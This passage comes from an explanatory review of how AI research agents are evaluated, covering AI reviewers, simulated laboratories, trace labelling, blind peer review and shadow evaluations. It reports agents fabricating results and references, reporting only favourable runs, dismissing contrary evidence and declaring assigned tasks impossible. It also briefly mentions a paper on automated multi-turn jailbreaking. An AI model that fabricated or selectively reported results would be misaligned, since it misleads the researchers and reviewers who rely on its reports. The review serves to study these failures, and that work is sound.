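Judged from the paper alone, Claude Code's work looks about as good as an average human submission, which would score 5.42 at ICLR's acceptance rate. But this reviewer barely distinguished good human papers from bad ones, scoring accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones. The conference's human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher, though that gap is somewhat inflated because their scores helped decide which papers were accepted. If the AI reviewer's scores follow a normal distribution, it would score a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

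The reviewer gives no verdict, so Zhang and colleagues classified each review as favouring acceptance or rejection. By this classification, the reviewer would have accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those that ICLR rejected. The resulting kappa is 0.24, lower than any value in the earlier table. The reviewer would have accepted 41% of Claude Code's papers, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's. The text of the reviews therefore showed a clear difference between Claude Code's papers and human work that Claude Code's average score did not.

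Access to the code and logs sometimes changed the verdict completely. Kimi Code's highest-rated paper, on privacy in compressed models, scored 5.30 when judged without them. All three reviewers who had access to the files gave it zero, a score their guidelines reserve for fabricated or trivial work. Only one of the 117 papers averaged 6, the level at which the guidelines call for revision rather than rejection.

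Two of the authors then inspected each paper together with its files, looking for specific faults:

| Share of papers with the fault | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings don't match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claims | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 21% | 18% | 33% |

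Zhang and colleagues group the first two faults under "fabricated results", but this category includes honest mistakes, since a paper counts if a setting in the text differs from the one in the code or if a real reference has the wrong details. Other cases were plainly invented, such as comparisons with methods that Kimi Code had never run. Codex kept its claims accurate partly by keeping them modest. It often called its work a pilot study, which explains how it had so few mismatches even though it ran too few experiments in 41% of its papers.

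These inspections show that many papers had faults that someone reading only the paper could easily miss. The drop in the reviewers' scores is weaker evidence that seeing the files helps, because the two kinds of review used different software and instructions. Reviewers with access to the files may simply have been harsher. The size of the drop also did not track the number of mismatches. Claude Code's and Kimi Code's scores fell by almost the same amount, although Kimi Code's papers had more than twice as many mismatches.

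*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested more directly whether AI auditors could detect four kinds of flaw in research by automated systems. One was running many experiments and reporting only the favourable results. The auditors did about as well as chance when they had only the paper, and much better when they also had the logs and code. This makes sense for selective reporting, because a paper that reports one good result looks the same whether the agent ran one experiment or 20.

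Giving AI reviewers access to files doesn't remove every bias. Both kinds of AI reviewer treated openness about negative results as a strength, although Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not give credit for it. The researchers themselves judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. They had already read the AI reviews, so their judgement is not an independent check on the AI reviewers. It also concerns agents from early 2026, and newer ones may write better papers.

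### Why evaluators still use them

Human grading costs far more than using an AI judge. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 12 hours to grade one PaperBench submission. At $100 an hour, that comes to $1,200, about 18 times the cost of their AI judge. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts spent 225 hours comparing two models on 100 goals. Because human grading is so slow and expensive, few evaluators could use it to test every new model, let alone repeat each test often enough to measure how much scores vary.

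An AI judge is also easier to use consistently than human experts. It doesn't always give the same work the same mark, but evaluators can run it repeatedly and measure how often the mark changes. They can keep the judge and its instructions fixed while they compare agents, or re-mark old submissions when a better judge becomes available. Doing this with people would mean bringing back the same experts, whose opinions might have changed.

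Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. Experts often disagreed with each other even on PRBench's carefully written items, and reviewers at scientific conferences are known to be inconsistent. Occasional disagreement with an expert is therefore not enough reason to reject an AI judge, since most experts would be rejected on the same grounds.

This is a good argument for using AI judges on the kinds of item they have been tested on, but a less convincing one for replacing people altogether. Different experts tend to make different mistakes, so asking five of them cancels some of the errors, whereas the same model mostly repeats its biases when asked five times. It is cheaper to have the judge mark everything and experts check a sample, with extra attention to surprisingly high scores.

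Evaluators also need to repeat the check as agents improve. JudgeEval tested judges on partial reproductions, and many of their faults may have been easy to see. A stronger agent may make fewer and subtler mistakes, and an agent trained against a similar judge may have learned to make its mistakes look convincing.

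## Scoring the steps: hypotheses, tests and revisions

A reviewer who reads only a finished paper can't see which ideas the agent dropped or why. Evaluators have two main ways to score that part of research. They can put the agent in a simulated laboratory, where it must find a hidden truth by choosing its own experiments, or they can label what each step in its trace did.

### Laboratories with a hidden truth

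The designers of a simulated laboratory know the answer because they built the world. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes the task formally. There is a hidden mechanism f*, such as an altered law of gravity. The agent proposes hypotheses and runs experiments, for instance by choosing two masses and a distance and reading off the force. It has a fixed budget of experiments and ends by submitting a final hypothesis ĥ. The aim is to minimise

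expected error = E[δ(ĥ, f*)]

where δ measures how far the hypothesis is from the truth and E is the average over many runs. Grading is easy because the answer is fixed, but the agent has to decide what to measure.

*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) is an early example, set on a text-based planet where agents walk around, pick up objects and use instruments. Its 120 tasks cover eight themes at three levels of difficulty, with five variants of each. In one task, the agent has to start a reactor by tuning it to crystals whose resonance frequencies are unknown. It can use several instruments to measure these crystals and others with known frequencies. It has to find which property determines the frequency and work out the equation. In one variant, the answer is frequency = 96 × density + 102.

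Each task has three scores. The first records whether the agent completed the task, and the second gives points for useful actions, such as measuring every crystal with the right instrument. A person or a language model assigns the third by checking whether the agent stated the explanation. The scores can differ widely. On a task about which nutrients alien plants need, an agent with GPT-4o earned 91% of the action points and grew the plants in three of five runs, but never stated the rule. All ten scientists who tried the task succeeded and earned 64% of the points for explanation.

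Scientists completed 66% of the tasks on the two harder levels, while the best agent completed 18%. The scientists, too, sometimes used brute force, such as trying every possible crystal frequency, so completing a task did not always mean they had made a discovery.

Later laboratories simulate more realistic science. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, tested agents in eight domains with a set of environments called Corral. Three of the domains hide something that the agent has to infer:

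- In the ion laboratory, the agent identifies metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, filtering out solids and doing flame tests. A program calculates each result from thermodynamic data. The sample is small, so wasted experiments are costly.
- In the circuit tasks, the agent measures the resistance between pairs of points and works out how up to 13 or more hidden resistors are connected.
- In the structure tasks, the agent requests spectra of an unknown compound and works out its molecular structure. One of the most informative measurements is marked as expensive.

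Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the three models tested. With one scaffold, it identified the ions in 60% of runs at the easiest level, which had a handful of candidates, and 28% at the hardest, which had 15 or more. GPT-4o identified them in 6% and 0% of runs.

### An unknown ion, step by step

This invented example uses the kinds of operation available in the ion laboratory. A colourless solution contains silver, lead or barium ions, and the agent has to find out which.

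| What happens | Label | Link |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds hydrochloric acid to part of the sample | Test | |
| A white solid forms | Evidence | Result of the test |
| "Barium would stay dissolved. This is probably silver." | Hypothesis | Based on the white solid |
| The agent filters out the solid and adds ammonia, which dissolves silver chloride | Test | Tests silver |
| The solid doesn't dissolve | Evidence | Result of the test |
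| "Silver chloride would have dissolved." | Judgement | Contradicts silver |
| "The ion must be lead." | Hypothesis | Updates the silver hypothesis |
| The agent adds chromate to a fresh part of the sample | Test | Tests lead |
| A yellow solid forms, where silver would have given a reddish one | Evidence | Result of the test |
| The agent submits "lead" | Final answer | |

An agent that stopped after the first white solid and guessed between silver and lead would be right about half the time. When it guessed right, it would get the same mark from the laboratory as the agent in the table, but its labels and links would show a hypothesis with no test attached.

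### Choosing good experiments

Evaluators can measure how well an agent chooses experiments by comparing its results when it chooses them with its results when they are chosen for it. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), which hides an unfamiliar force law in a simulated world, makes this comparison. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison in *SciGame*, and the models they test include GPT-6 Astra.

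Zhao and colleagues took laws from 23 papers published between April 30 and September 15, 2026, and made an altered version of each. Agents either received the results of four preset experiments or chose their own experiments. On the altered laws, GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula in 9.7% of runs with preset experiments and 16.7% with its own. GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 8.3% to 1.4%. Each percentage is based on 72 runs, so each change is a difference of only five runs. On the unaltered laws, Terra fell from 15 successes to five, which is stronger evidence that a weaker model can do worse when it chooses its own experiments. Terra may have done worse partly because it stopped too early, since agents that chose their own experiments also decided when to stop.

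Zhao and colleagues also tested the nine models on original and altered versions of 20 classical laws. With four preset experiments, the models found the original formula in 58.6% of runs on average but never found an altered one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the original laws keeps models from accepting the altered ones. Another possible reason is that four results are too few to determine an unfamiliar formula, whereas models can use memory to fill gaps in the data for the original laws.

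In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) of ARIA, a British research funding agency, ran a similar test with fewer limits. They gave agents up to 24 hours in each of five virtual worlds with about five hidden rules apiece. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither found more than three. The scoring is generous because it takes the best of three runs and does not penalize false rules, so an agent that proposed five true rules and ten false ones would get full marks.

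In a task where agents mixed 40 compounds to make the best possible material, the two researchers also charged them for each experiment after the first 15. When agents could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 found better materials than GPT-5.4 on average, but it ran about 159 experiments to GPT-5.4's 35, so which agent did better depends on what an experiment costs. The measurements were noisy but the final score was not, so an agent that trusted one lucky reading could submit a poor material.

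### Turning a trace into a graph

A simulated laboratory mostly scores the final answer. To study how agents reached their answers, Ríos-García and colleagues took 626 traces from a project of more than 25,000 runs. In a first pass through each trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and commitments (settling on an answer that the evidence doesn't yet fully support). In a second pass, it added links between them, including an "update" link from an old hypothesis to its replacement. Every label and link needed a supporting quotation from the trace.

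A program then searched the graphs for patterns. For example, a hypothesis with no link to any test counts as an untested claim, and evidence that leads to no judgement or hypothesis counts as ignored. The table shows the share of traces in which each pattern appeared.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
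| Untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

On one molecular structure task, Claude retrieved 20 possible molecules, including the correct one, and then guessed at other structures without using the list. On another, it proposed an isopropyl ester, which should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the real spectrum showed three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then dismissed the mismatch as a simulation error and submitted that molecule anyway.

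### How much do the percentages show?

The 68% is the share of traces in which an agent failed to use at least one result, so agents may have ignored much less than 68% of their evidence. If an agent received 15 results and had a 7% chance of failing to use each one, independently of the others, about 66% of its traces would contain at least one unused result (1 − 0.93¹⁵ = 0.66).

Some unused results don't matter, either, because the labelling rules count everything a tool returns as evidence, even a list of files. This may be why ignored evidence was more common in routine computing tasks (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). It was also most common in the traces of Claude, the most successful model, and least common in those of GPT-OSS, which did worst with the scaffold used for this analysis. The frequency of ignored evidence is therefore a poor measure of how well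 an agent does science.

The 26% for revision is more informative, since the models that revised more also tended to succeed more. But an agent whose first hypothesis was correct had nothing to revise. Unresolved contradictions are a better sign of trouble, and they appeared in 23% of Claude's traces and 24% of GPT-4o's. The revision figures also need checking, because an appendix to the same paper puts revision after contrary evidence at 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, while its detailed table gives 41% and 21%.

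To test the labelling, three experts reviewed 25 of the traces and accepted 95.7% of the model's labels and links. They agreed with each other on 92.6%, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.07. Kappa can be very low when nearly every label is acceptable, so Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version that assumes chance agreement of 50%:

adjusted kappa = 2 × agreement − 1 = 0.85

Together, the two figures suggest that the experts rarely objected to a label but hardly agreed on which labels were wrong.

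A harder problem is that ignored evidence shows up as a missing link, which could also be a labelling error. The labelling model was told to leave out any link it was unsure of. It also read each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily have missed the connection if an agent used a result 25 messages later. Experts who check the model's links won't necessarily notice missing ones.

The method also depends on what agents write down. An agent may consider a result and dismiss it without saying so, or write a justification for an answer it had already chosen. *EvoSCM* (2026) addresses part of this problem by having the agent keep its beliefs in an explicit causal model, so that readers can link each revision to the evidence behind it. Even so, this doesn't prove that the recorded beliefs guided the agent's actions.

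The study also did not label any human traces. Its claim that a human practitioner would adapt their reasoning style to the task is plausible, but nobody knows how often scientists working on the same problems would leave a result unused.

### Reliability, models and scaffolds

Ríos-García and colleagues ran tasks repeatedly to see how consistent agents were. On the ion and structure tasks, the chance that every attempt succeeded (pass^k) fell below 5% after four to six attempts. A low figure is unsurprising because the experiment drew on tasks with success rates between 20% and 80%. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, five independent attempts will all succeed only about 3% of the time.

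They also started agents partway through earlier runs. On the ion and structure tasks, the first steps of a successful run helped little, and agents improved only when they received nearly all of it. Starting from the late steps of a failed run cut success to 12% or less. The researchers conclude that bad reasoning anchors the agent. In the ion laboratory, though, the agent also inherited the results of poor choices, because the software repeated every earlier experiment and used up the sample again.

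A separate analysis asked whether the model or the scaffold mattered more. Each model answered between 20 and 29 multiple-choice reasoning questions per domain. The researchers then estimated its reasoning ability, θ, from

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of a question and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When they used these estimates to predict success on the full tasks, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance. The domain and level of difficulty accounted for 30.1% and the scaffold for 1.5%.

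The 1.5% is weak evidence that scaffolds don't matter. The study compared only two simple scaffolds, and its statistical model assumed that switching between them had the same effect on every AI model, when the effect clearly varied. On a task about building catalyst surfaces, GPT-OSS scored 0% with one scaffold and 100% with the other, probably because of formatting errors. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 36 percentage points on CORE-Bench from a change of scaffold.

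### What newer models do

All three models are old by late 2026, and later studies cover their successors only partly. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes a run by DeepSeek V4 Pro that resembles Claude's error with the ester. The agent created artificial data to test a hypothesis about detecting slips, and reported the hypothesis as refuted because no method exceeded 85% accuracy. It rightly raised the possibility that its data might be harder than real data, but dismissed it for irrelevant reasons. An earlier version of its data, with larger slips, had given 100% accuracy. A single run can't show how common this kind of error is, but it does show that a newer model can still make it.

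*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (November 2026) instead traces the difficulty to agents' inability to work out what results each possible cause would produce. Its agents could often repair a simulated biological system without finding out what had gone wrong, even though in most sessions they had obtained evidence that could separate the possible causes. When they saw a piece of evidence in isolation, they interpreted it correctly and revised their hypotheses reliably. They could also find the decisive result in a long record if someone told them what to expect from each cause.

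This suggests that agents may have failed to work out what some of the evidence they were counted as ignoring meant. In the ion example, an agent that didn't know that ammonia dissolves silver chloride would learn nothing from the solid that remained, and telling it to pay more attention to evidence wouldn't help.

Evaluators can also locate an agent's failures from its actions, without relying on its written reasoning. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gives some agents a wrong hypothesis at the start and compares them with agents given none. It records whether each agent finds documents with opposing evidence, opens them and answers correctly. Some models found less opposing evidence or opened less of it, while others opened it and still answered wrongly.

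Whether an agent revises its beliefs seems to depend on its scaffold as well as its model. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that only had to plan its work went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, but never stated a belief and then updated it. When a protocol required it to state a belief for every hypothesis, it revised its beliefs in both directions on every task. However, a stated change of belief doesn't necessarily mean the agent reached a better conclusion.

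None of these studies used the same labels as Ríos-García and colleagues, so they can't show whether the 68% or the 26% has changed. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) annotated 10,926 steps but looked for different behaviors, such as whether an agent changed only one variable at a time.

### Should the steps count at all?

A reasonable objection to labelling an agent's steps is that science judges results. A new catalyst works or doesn't, whatever the chemist was thinking. Human scientists also cling to favourite theories and overlook data, and the field corrects many of their mistakes through criticism and replication. Labels may even penalise good work, because an agent that settles a question with one decisive experiment would miss the credit given for using several independent tests.

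The usual reason for scoring steps is that a single result mixes skill with luck, as *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) argues. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which compares agents' beliefs with those of an ideal statistical reasoner, gives an example. An agent that becomes certain after one experiment may happen to be right, and on that run it will beat the ideal reasoner, which is still weighing the alternatives. On a new problem, becoming certain that early may lead it to the wrong answer. Good steps should therefore predict reliability better than one good result does.

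This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Ignored evidence was most common in the traces of the most successful model, so at least one of the labelled patterns predicts success poorly. Evaluators can also measure reliability without looking at any steps, as Ríos-García and colleagues did, by running an agent many times and counting its correct answers.

However, counting correct answers requires a way to recognise them, and much open-ended research has none. If an agent claims to have found a new effect, nobody can look up whether it is right. The claim's credibility then depends largely on whether the agent ran the experiment most likely to refute it and reported the result. Scientists already judge each other's work this way, and a paper with no controls convinces few readers even if its conclusion later proves true.

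The steps are therefore most useful as evidence about a result that nobody can check directly. Grading them separately for good scientific practice is the least useful way to score them, and an answer key, where one exists, should normally take priority. Ríos-García and colleagues suggest training models on the reasoning process itself. This might help, but a model rewarded for traces that contain hypotheses and revisions could learn to write them without acting on them. It is harder to pass a test this way if the test changes the evidence and checks whether the answer changes too, as evidence-grounded accuracy does.

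### What a simulated laboratory leaves out

An agent in any of these laboratories starts with a question that somebody else chose and that is known to have an answer. It never has to decide whether a question is too vague, too hard or not worth the money. In real investigations, the goal also often changes. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that no single reward can capture this, because what counts as success depends on the findings.

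Simulated instruments are also too reliable. Some designers add random noise, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) bases its noise on the scatter in real data, which is more realistic. But a real instrument can also drift, break or measure something other than the quantity on its label. Corral includes one real instrument, an atomic force microscope. Claude completed every run when the task specified all the scan settings and none at the two levels with the least guidance. Each level had only one task, and the instructions changed along with the difficulty, so these results don't show how much using a real instrument contributed to the failures.

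*Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) comes closer to real research by basing its tasks on published experiments. The agent decides what to measure within a budget, then produces a model that predicts new results. But the benchmark sets the objective and lists the possible designs in advance.

The hardest thing to simulate is a cause nobody has thought of. Jansen and colleagues planted false leads in their virtual world, such as slightly radioactive food in a task where mould was making colonists ill. An agent can find the mould because the designers put it there and provided instruments that respond to it. In a real laboratory, the cause may be a contaminated reagent, or something no available instrument can detect.

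## Review by peers and by the authors of the original study

People can also grade open-ended work by reading it. Scientists already do this through peer review, in which a conference or journal sends a paper to other researchers and uses their reports to decide whether to accept it. In blind review, the reviewers don't know who wrote the paper. Some developers have tested research agents this way, since an agent's paper then has to meet the same standard as everyone else's.

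### AI-written papers under blind review

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist, a system that produces complete machine learning papers. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that starts from a broad theme, proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. The system organises the experiments as a tree in which each node holds a program and its output. At each step it picks several nodes to extend, debugging some of the programs that crashed and refining the most promising of the others. A language model selects the programs to refine based on their results and plots.

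The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 on negative and unexpected results. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell below it. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had arranged with the organisers beforehand.

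The paper tested whether a neural network handles new combinations of familiar parts better when training penalises large changes in its internal representations from one step to the next. The experiments showed no clear benefit. The reviewers liked the paper's account of this failure, and asked for a better justification of the method and for tests on other networks and tasks. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found a more basic problem. The training and test data overlapped by about 57%, so the test couldn't show how well the network handled new cases. The reviewers could hardly have noticed this overlap from the paper alone.

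The workshop also had a fairly low bar. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the same project, reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, and the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one getting in was 97% (1 − 0.3³). One acceptance in three is therefore no sign that the papers were better than the typical submission. The team judged that none of them was good enough for the main conference.

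Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met a higher standard by producing a paper that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, accepted for its main proceedings. The paper presents an automated way to get language models to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. But Kirgis and colleagues note in their overview of such tests that people helped with the manuscript, the internal review and the rebuttal, the written reply to reviewers. The acceptance is therefore better evidence about a system working with researchers than about a system working alone.

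### Two committees, the same papers

Even for human papers, acceptance depends a good deal on who happens to review them. In 2014, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results:

| | Committee B accepted | Committee B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepted | 22 | 22 |
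| Committee A rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Most of their agreement was on rejections, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, and the committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. To see how good that is, suppose that both committees had accepted a share p of the papers at random. They would then have disagreed on

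expected disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Two committees that accepted papers independently at random, at the actual acceptance rate of 22.7%, would disagree on 35.1% of them. The real committees disagreed about a third less often, giving a kappa of about 0.35. The two experts who marked PRBench's narrow items reached a kappa of 0.59.

The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

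Acceptance is still some evidence that a paper is good. In the 2014 data, each committee accepted about 26% of papers overall, about 51% of those the other committee had accepted, and about 18% of those the other had rejected. However, a second committee would reject many accepted papers and accept some rejected ones.

### Submissions that nobody hears about

Chance matters much more when a developer can submit many papers. If each paper independently has a 10% chance of acceptance, at least one of 20 submissions will be accepted 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88). Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents can write papers cheaply and that developers don't have to disclose rejections, so an acceptance is weak evidence of how reliably a system does good research.

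Sakana's team avoided this problem by sending its three submissions only to the workshop and reporting all of them. But people had already done a lot of selecting. The team picked three of the roughly 40 ideas the system proposed, ran each several times from different random starting points, and chose the best of the finished papers. Lu and colleagues say they also checked whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea.

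Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that survives review, and they leave the success rate to future work. Their method suits that aim, but it is less suitable for testing whether the system can do research by itself, because much of a researcher's skill is judging which of 40 ideas deserves an experiment and which finished result is sound.

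Lu and colleagues call blind review perhaps the "ultimate and fairest test" of an AI research system. It prevents reviewers from marking a paper down because an AI wrote it, but they have only a few hours, may not know the topic well and don't have to check everything. NeurIPS, for example, asks them to examine a paper's main arguments, not to verify every line. NDTV reports that a research team later found two AI systems, including AI Scientist-v2, fabricating results when experiments went badly, or running an experiment several times and reporting only the best outcome. Shah, one of the researchers, said that even a paper's human author could easily miss such problems.

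### Grading by people who have studied the question

Kirgis and colleagues tried to keep the task open-ended while finding better-informed reviewers. In their "shadow evaluations", an agent gets the main question of a paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up or remember the findings. The paper's authors then grade the agent's answer. They have spent months on the same question, so they can judge the work in detail. Shadow evaluations are a form of open-world evaluation, a term that *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) uses for small numbers of long, messy, realistic tasks that people assess closely.

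The August 2026 study used two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS:

- The Personas paper asks whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality by changing its weights, the numbers that it learned in training. The agent had to provide a method, evidence on whether the traits could be combined independently, and a test of their effect on some behaviour it hadn't trained for.
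- The TabPFN paper concerns models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but ignores harmless changes in the data. The alarm also had to exploit something special about this type of model.

The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought would be enough. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Each agent had $3,000 for model use, additional credit for graphics processors, full control of a virtual machine and access to the web. It could also start other agents and get feedback from its own AI reviewer and three outside reviewing tools.

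The agents had a five-day deadline. Both then handed in papers that their own reviewer had rated "Weak Reject", along with a list of what they would do next, so the team gave them a sixth day. People stepped in two other times, to work around a fault in OpenClaw and to ask for a more readable version of each paper.

### Good engineering, rejected papers

The authors filled in the standard NeurIPS review form and rejected both papers:

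| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4/5 | 5/5 |

The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal could do better than methods that ignore the model's internals. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". In Nguyen's experience these signals don't work either, so the objection was only to the general claim. The agent also proposed its own alarm, which Nguyen considered a copy of earlier methods. The alarm's score for telling harmful changes from harmless ones fell from 0.76 on artificial changes to 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is chance.

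For the Personas paper, the agent chose five traits, such as cheerful and formal, apparently by hand. It trained a model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words in the model's output. David Africa, the reviewer, thought this measure was weak and possibly circular, because a model can learn to repeat cheerful words without becoming more cheerful in any other way. The results also did not extend from five traits to ten. Africa did find one result interesting, that a model can pick up the style of harmful answers without giving harmful advice.

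The agents did much better at the practical side of the research. They ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of GPU hours and fixed nearly every technical problem by themselves. On the TabPFN project, the agent worked out that four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Both authors were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

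Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their papers look better. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time. The agents tended to drop attractive claims and report negative results.

Before seeing any of this, 12 of the project's collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. Of the 11 who predicted specific events, nine expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve, and seven expected selective reporting. The agents did better on these points than these AI researchers had expected, which makes it harder to dismiss the poor grades as the result of low expectations alone.

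### Five failure modes

The team read the logs to find out why agents that could run the experiments had produced such weak papers. It describes five recurring problems:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs. They dropped ambitious hypotheses after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the weak negative results as important findings.
- They didn't respond creatively to criticism. In about 15 rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
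- They didn't backtrack from a failing approach. The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six ideas in its first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left before the original deadline, it settled on arguing that the alarm it had been asked for was impossible.
- They used their resources badly. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
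- They lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Only one of the two agents used its prepaid credit for the best of the reviewing tools.

Some of these findings are firmer than others. Anyone can check the logs to see how much money was left or when an agent stopped exploring. Calling a response uncreative takes judgement, and the collaborators disagreed about it. Some preferred to describe the problem as faulty reasoning or as "epistemic lock-in", where an agent can't abandon a view it has formed.

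The task may have encouraged one of the failures. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had made no progress, so writing up a negative result was a natural choice. But they had time to start again and could have used a new helper agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. Agents in *Into the Unknown* also often reported a shortfall instead of trying another approach.

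### A second model and scaffold

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check that OpenClaw hadn't caused the problems. If the agent stopped early, the software restarted it with a new AI review of its draft. This agent found and used real data that had changed over time, which the first agent had done only for a few final experiments. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly. But its experiments were again too small, it again contributed nothing new, and its paper had badly formatted figures.

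The new agent also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Most of the money went to trying out hypotheses, and by the time the agent began to test one on a larger scale, it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a larger budget would not have changed the main results, partly because the first two agents left so much unspent. That is reasonable for those agents, but the argument is weaker for the third, which ran out of money. They accept that this partly explains the third agent's small experiments. The repeat is good evidence that the failures weren't peculiar to OpenClaw, but weaker evidence about the quality of the resulting paper, because the published expert scores cover only the first two papers and the team judged the third itself.

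### Objections to the shadow evaluations

Two failures in two attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 84%. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, but reply that the same problems appeared in two earlier trial runs and in the repeat. Those recurring problems, and how far the papers fell below the bar, are stronger reasons to take the result seriously than the number of failures. The result applies only to ambitious empirical work of the kind people submit to NeurIPS, and agents might do better on more routine questions.

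The reviewers are a bigger concern. They knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred way of answering the question, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", but marked this as a comment to leave out of a real review. An agent that found a good but very different answer might therefore get less credit than it deserved.

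Kirgis and colleagues answer that the papers were clearly poor and that other experts can examine the material they released, though one of the agents' papers and its detailed logs remain private because the original study isn't public. The reply is fairly convincing for these two papers, because the AI reviewers, which had no rival method to defend, also objected to the hand-picked traits and the sweeping negative claim. For a stronger paper, where the decision was close, the reviewers' preferences could easily decide the outcome.

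The timing of the grading could also matter in a close case. *Into the Unknown* fixes the conditions for success before an agent starts, and its authors point out that the reviewers in shadow evaluations graded only after the papers existed. Grading afterwards lets a reviewer reward something unexpected, but it also lets the reviewer shift the standard to suit their opinion of the paper. The original authors could also grade attempts by human researchers given the same six days, without being told which papers came from agents. Since the original authors had worked for months, this would show how much of the low score reflects the short deadline.

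Critics have also questioned the scaffold. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, reports that Cong Lu, one of the AI Scientist's creators, found the work interesting but thought the agents had too few guardrails. He thought a more restrictive scaffold could easily fix some of the problems. Eleven of the 12 collaborators had said in advance that a better scaffold would, or might, make up for a failure. OpenClaw also had a fault that forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the other, and each restart lost some context.

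Sayash Kapoor, a leader of the project, replied that the team had tried to give the agents a fair chance and even extended the deadline. The run with more restarts did not fail differently from the other, and Codex didn't have the fault. Kirgis and colleagues had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold after the trial runs, with little success. A much better scaffold may still be possible, but these results suggest that the obvious repairs are not enough.

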